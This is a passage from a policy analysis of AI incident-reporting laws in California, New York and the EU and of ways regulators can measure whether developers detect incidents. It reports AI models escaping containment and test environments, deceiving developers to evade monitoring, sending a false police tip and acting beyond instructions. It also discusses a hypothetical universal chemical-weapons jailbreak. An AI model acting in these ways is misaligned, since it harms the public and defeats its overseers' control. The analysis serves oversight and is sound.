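4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading control.

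According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments to the bill limited some incident categories to actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version, signed in March 2026, adopts some of California's key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

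The EU column below covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| | California | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
| Trigger | One of the four events above | A "critical safety incident" | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
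| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publicity | Exempt from public records requests; anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Annual report by a new state office | Confidential |
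| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's reporting duty covers every developer of a frontier model, but the penalty for violating it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's original bill allowed much larger fines, up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

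The EU's Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay" for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

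The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2026, EU lawmakers moved to postpone the rules for these systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay doesn't affect the duty for general-purpose models.

### Will the state laws last?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. An executive order in December 2025 sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reports. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase a state's laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). Congress can override them, but only by passing a law. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft bill that would override state AI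 laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

In November 2026, California officials and outside experts recommended broader incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These recommendations are not law. OpenAI had asked the state in August to expand SB 53's safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

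The federal government has begun to build its own reporting channel. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Days later, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation (*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, 2026). The document defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromises the limits its operator set. It defines near misses separately, and developers can report them to all three agencies.

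California and New York both let their agencies accept suitable federal standards in place of their own reporting rules (the law firm Davis Polk describes New York's version). Substitution would reduce paperwork, but the October practices are a poor candidate because they cover training and evaluation rather than misuse by customers.

### What "actively exploited" adds

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products, even if nobody has proved that the attack did damage. AI law has no equivalent requirement. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without permission. The manufacturer sends a warning to a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours, more detail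 within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

Since 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a public list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Published attack code alone isn't enough. At the end of 2025, the list had roughly 1,500 entries, out of more than 300,000 flaws with CVE identifiers. The directive that created the list normally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix a newly discovered flaw on it.

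A severity score measures how bad an attack would be, while CISA's list records that attacks are happening. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that exposed passwords and keys in the memory of web servers, scored only 5.0 out of 10 in the version of CVSS then in use. Within days, an attacker had used it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. An administrator who fixed the highest-scoring flaws first would have fixed many that no one was exploiting before reaching Heartbleed. Within a day of becoming public, Log4Shell had a score of 10 and was on CISA's list.

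Developers could use a similar list for jailbreaks to see which ones criminals are using. But a jailbreak would be listed only after somebody noticed the misuse, so its absence would be weak evidence that nobody was using it.

### A universal jailbreak with no known victim

Suppose a researcher shows a developer a universal jailbreak that makes its model give expert-level help with chemical weapons. The developer confirms that the jailbreak works and finds no sign that anyone has misused it. Does the developer have to tell a government?

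In California, the developer would almost certainly not have to report this jailbreak. No one has stolen the weights or been harmed, and the developer has not lost control of the model. The fourth reporting trigger does not require harm, but it covers a model that deceives its developer, and here a user has bypassed the safeguards. A jailbreak that makes the model disguise its answers to get past the developer's output filter would be a closer case.

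Under the EU's definition, a serious incident must directly or indirectly lead to one of the listed harms, so the jailbreak alone doesn't qualify either. A company that has signed the Code may still have to update the safety report it files with the AI Office if the jailbreak undermines its reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable. The US agencies' October practices exclude actions that an attacker directs, so they don't cover jailbreaks.

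The table shows what would change as the developer learned more. The last column applies the Cyber Resilience Act's test on the doubtful assumption that jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities.

| What the developer learns | California | EU AI Act | "Actively exploited" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak works | No report | No report | No report |
| A criminal is using it, with no known victim | No report | No report | 24 hours |
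| An attack it helped with kills one person | Probably no report | 10 days, under the Code | 24 hours from the first sign of criminal use |
| The attack kills 60 people | 15 days | 10 days, under the Code | 24 hours from the first sign of criminal use |

The second row is the most serious gap, because a warning at that stage could still prevent the deaths in the rows below it.

California's definition has another gap: its cyber category excludes attacks carried out with meaningful human oversight. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to write an exploit and then personally directs an attack on a hospital network, the attack falls outside that category, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion.

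A regulator that issues certificates can act before lawmakers close these gaps. It can require developers, as a condition of certification, to report any confirmed universal jailbreak and any sign that criminals are using one.

### Why raw counts mislead

Three counts of AI incidents reported within about two months in fall 2026 differed widely, but they could all be right because they measured different things. OpenAI disclosed six incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The California governor's office referred to dozens in which models had escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that leading companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

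Counts can mislead even when everyone uses the same definition. Suppose two developers' models each cause 100 serious incidents in a year.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 100 | 100 |
| Share the developer detects | 80% | 10% |
| Incidents reported | 80 | 10 |
| Conversations | 2 billion | 500 million |
| Reported incidents per billion conversations | 40 | 20 |
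| Actual incidents per billion conversations | 50 | 200 |

Developer B's model causes four times as many incidents per conversation as developer A's. But A reports twice as many per conversation because its monitoring catches a larger share of them, and eight times as many in total because its model is also used more. A regulator that punished developers for high counts would punish A for its better monitoring.

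Trends can mislead in the same way. If B raised its detection rate to 50% while better safeguards cut its incidents to 60, its reports would triple from 10 to 30.

Incident rates also depend on how use is measured. An agent that works for eight hours has more opportunities to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question, so counting each as one conversation would make agents look more dangerous than they are. Hours of work would be a better measure for agents.

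### Testing whether developers notice

A regulator can estimate the true number of incidents by dividing the reported number by the detection rate, if it can measure that rate. One way to measure it is to plant test cases, as undercover testers do at airports. In 2015, ABC News reported that testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past US screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody could have calculated that failure rate from the number of weapons confiscated.

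For an AI developer, the procedure could be:

1. The regulator opens ordinary customer accounts and records in a sealed file what each tester will do and when.
2. The testers act out misuse through these accounts, with simulated targets and no real victims.
3. The regulator checks whether the monitoring flagged each case, whether an employee investigated it, and whether a report would have gone out on time.
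4. It then reveals the cases, so that the developer can remove them from its statistics.

The third step should record each stage separately. If monitoring flags half of incidents, staff pursue 80% of those flagged, and the legal department reports 90% of those pursued, only 36% of incidents reach the regulator. Better classifiers would improve the monitoring stage but not the other two.

A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate. If B's staff catch 5 of 50, the measured detection rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%, so B's ten reports could represent between about 46 and 300 incidents. If they catch 50 of 500, the range narrows to between about 77 and 133 incidents. The true number is probably higher than these estimates, because testers can act out only the kinds of misuse they already know about, and those are easier to detect.

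Inspecting logs can find misuse that nobody thought to plant. A random sample of a million of B's 500 million conversations would contain an average of only 0.2 incidents, so inspectors should concentrate on conversations that the classifiers scored as suspicious but did not flag. If experts read 500 of the 10,000 highest-scoring ones and find four incidents, there are probably about 80 in that group. Once somebody discovers a new attack, inspectors can also search old logs for it.

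Incidents that outsiders discover provide another check. If police and victims confirm 20 in a year and the developer already knew about two of them, its detection rate for that kind of incident is about 10%.

These methods require records. Under the October practices, developers should validate their monitors, preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. But some business customers pay for services that store no conversations, and the developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it on their own machines. A regulator should therefore report what share of use a developer can monitor.

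Detection also determines when legal deadlines begin. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, Hoefer writes. California's law wouldn't have required a report, since nobody came to harm. If it had, the 15 days would have started only in late September, so Anthropic could have met the deadline more than two months after the event. Under this rule, a developer could avoid ever missing a deadline by not looking for incidents. Publishing the time from each incident to its detection, as well as from detection to report, would expose slow detection.

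### What the records have revealed so far

Companies have been legally required to report incidents to California for less than a year, and the public can't see their reports. The first anonymized summary is due from January 1, 2027. If only one or two companies have filed reports, the summary may have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying them.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to enforce the reporting duty. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the accusation, according to Fortune (2026). The group could compare the release with the safety commitments that the law requires companies to publish. Outsiders could not check for a missing incident report in the same way, although SB 53 protects employees who reveal violations to the authorities.

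The Hugging Face break-in shows how much discretion the law leaves companies over reporting. KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, because nobody died or was injured and the models were undergoing a safety evaluation. The first reason holds for the triggers that require harm. The second is less certain, because the exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one measured hacking skill. It is also debatable whether the models' escape counted as deception. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident.

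Voluntary disclosures have revealed more so far. Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after a practice version of the form failed to load. Nobody had attacked the model or asked it to misbehave, so a jailbreak test wouldn't have caught this. But as of KQED's report in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. The other developers may have had no such incidents, missed them or chosen not to disclose them.

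Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). This may help them block an attack that moves from one model to another, but it doesn't help a regulator compare the companies, because the information circulates only among them.

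The public AI Incident Database collects reports of harm so that companies don't keep repeating each other's mistakes. Its founder cites aviation's practice of studying every accident as the example to follow. Testers can use the database to find types of failure they haven't considered. It can't provide failure rates, because it depends heavily on news coverage and rarely includes near misses or misuse visible only in a company's logs.

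### Burden, confidentiality and liability

Companies object that reporting takes time away from fixing the problem. The burden is small if the duty covers only deaths and disasters, but could be large if it covers every suspicious event. At two hours each, 20,000 reports would take 40,000 hours, about a year's work for 20 full-time employees, and the government would need people to read them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, identifies how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks.

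Requiring different reports for different events would reduce the reporting burden. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to make reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses. The companies that most need watching would probably report few near misses voluntarily. A regulator could require a monthly table of near misses, sorted by type, which would take little work to produce.

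Confidentiality is also a reasonable objection, since a detailed report may contain a working attack. A regulator can withhold the details, as with bug bounties, and still publish the number of incidents, their severity and how long the developer took to notice them.

Liability is harder to deal with because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could help somebody sue the company. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore recommends a safe harbor that protects companies from liability arising from their participation. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's narrower protection, notifying doesn't by itself increase a company's liability.

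US aviation offers a workable precedent. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot files within ten days, the aviation regulator generally doesn't impose a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. An AI regulator could likewise waive fines for near misses that developers report promptly, and keep the reports out of court. People harmed by an incident should still be able to obtain the underlying logs and sue, since otherwise a company could escape responsibility by reporting the incident first.
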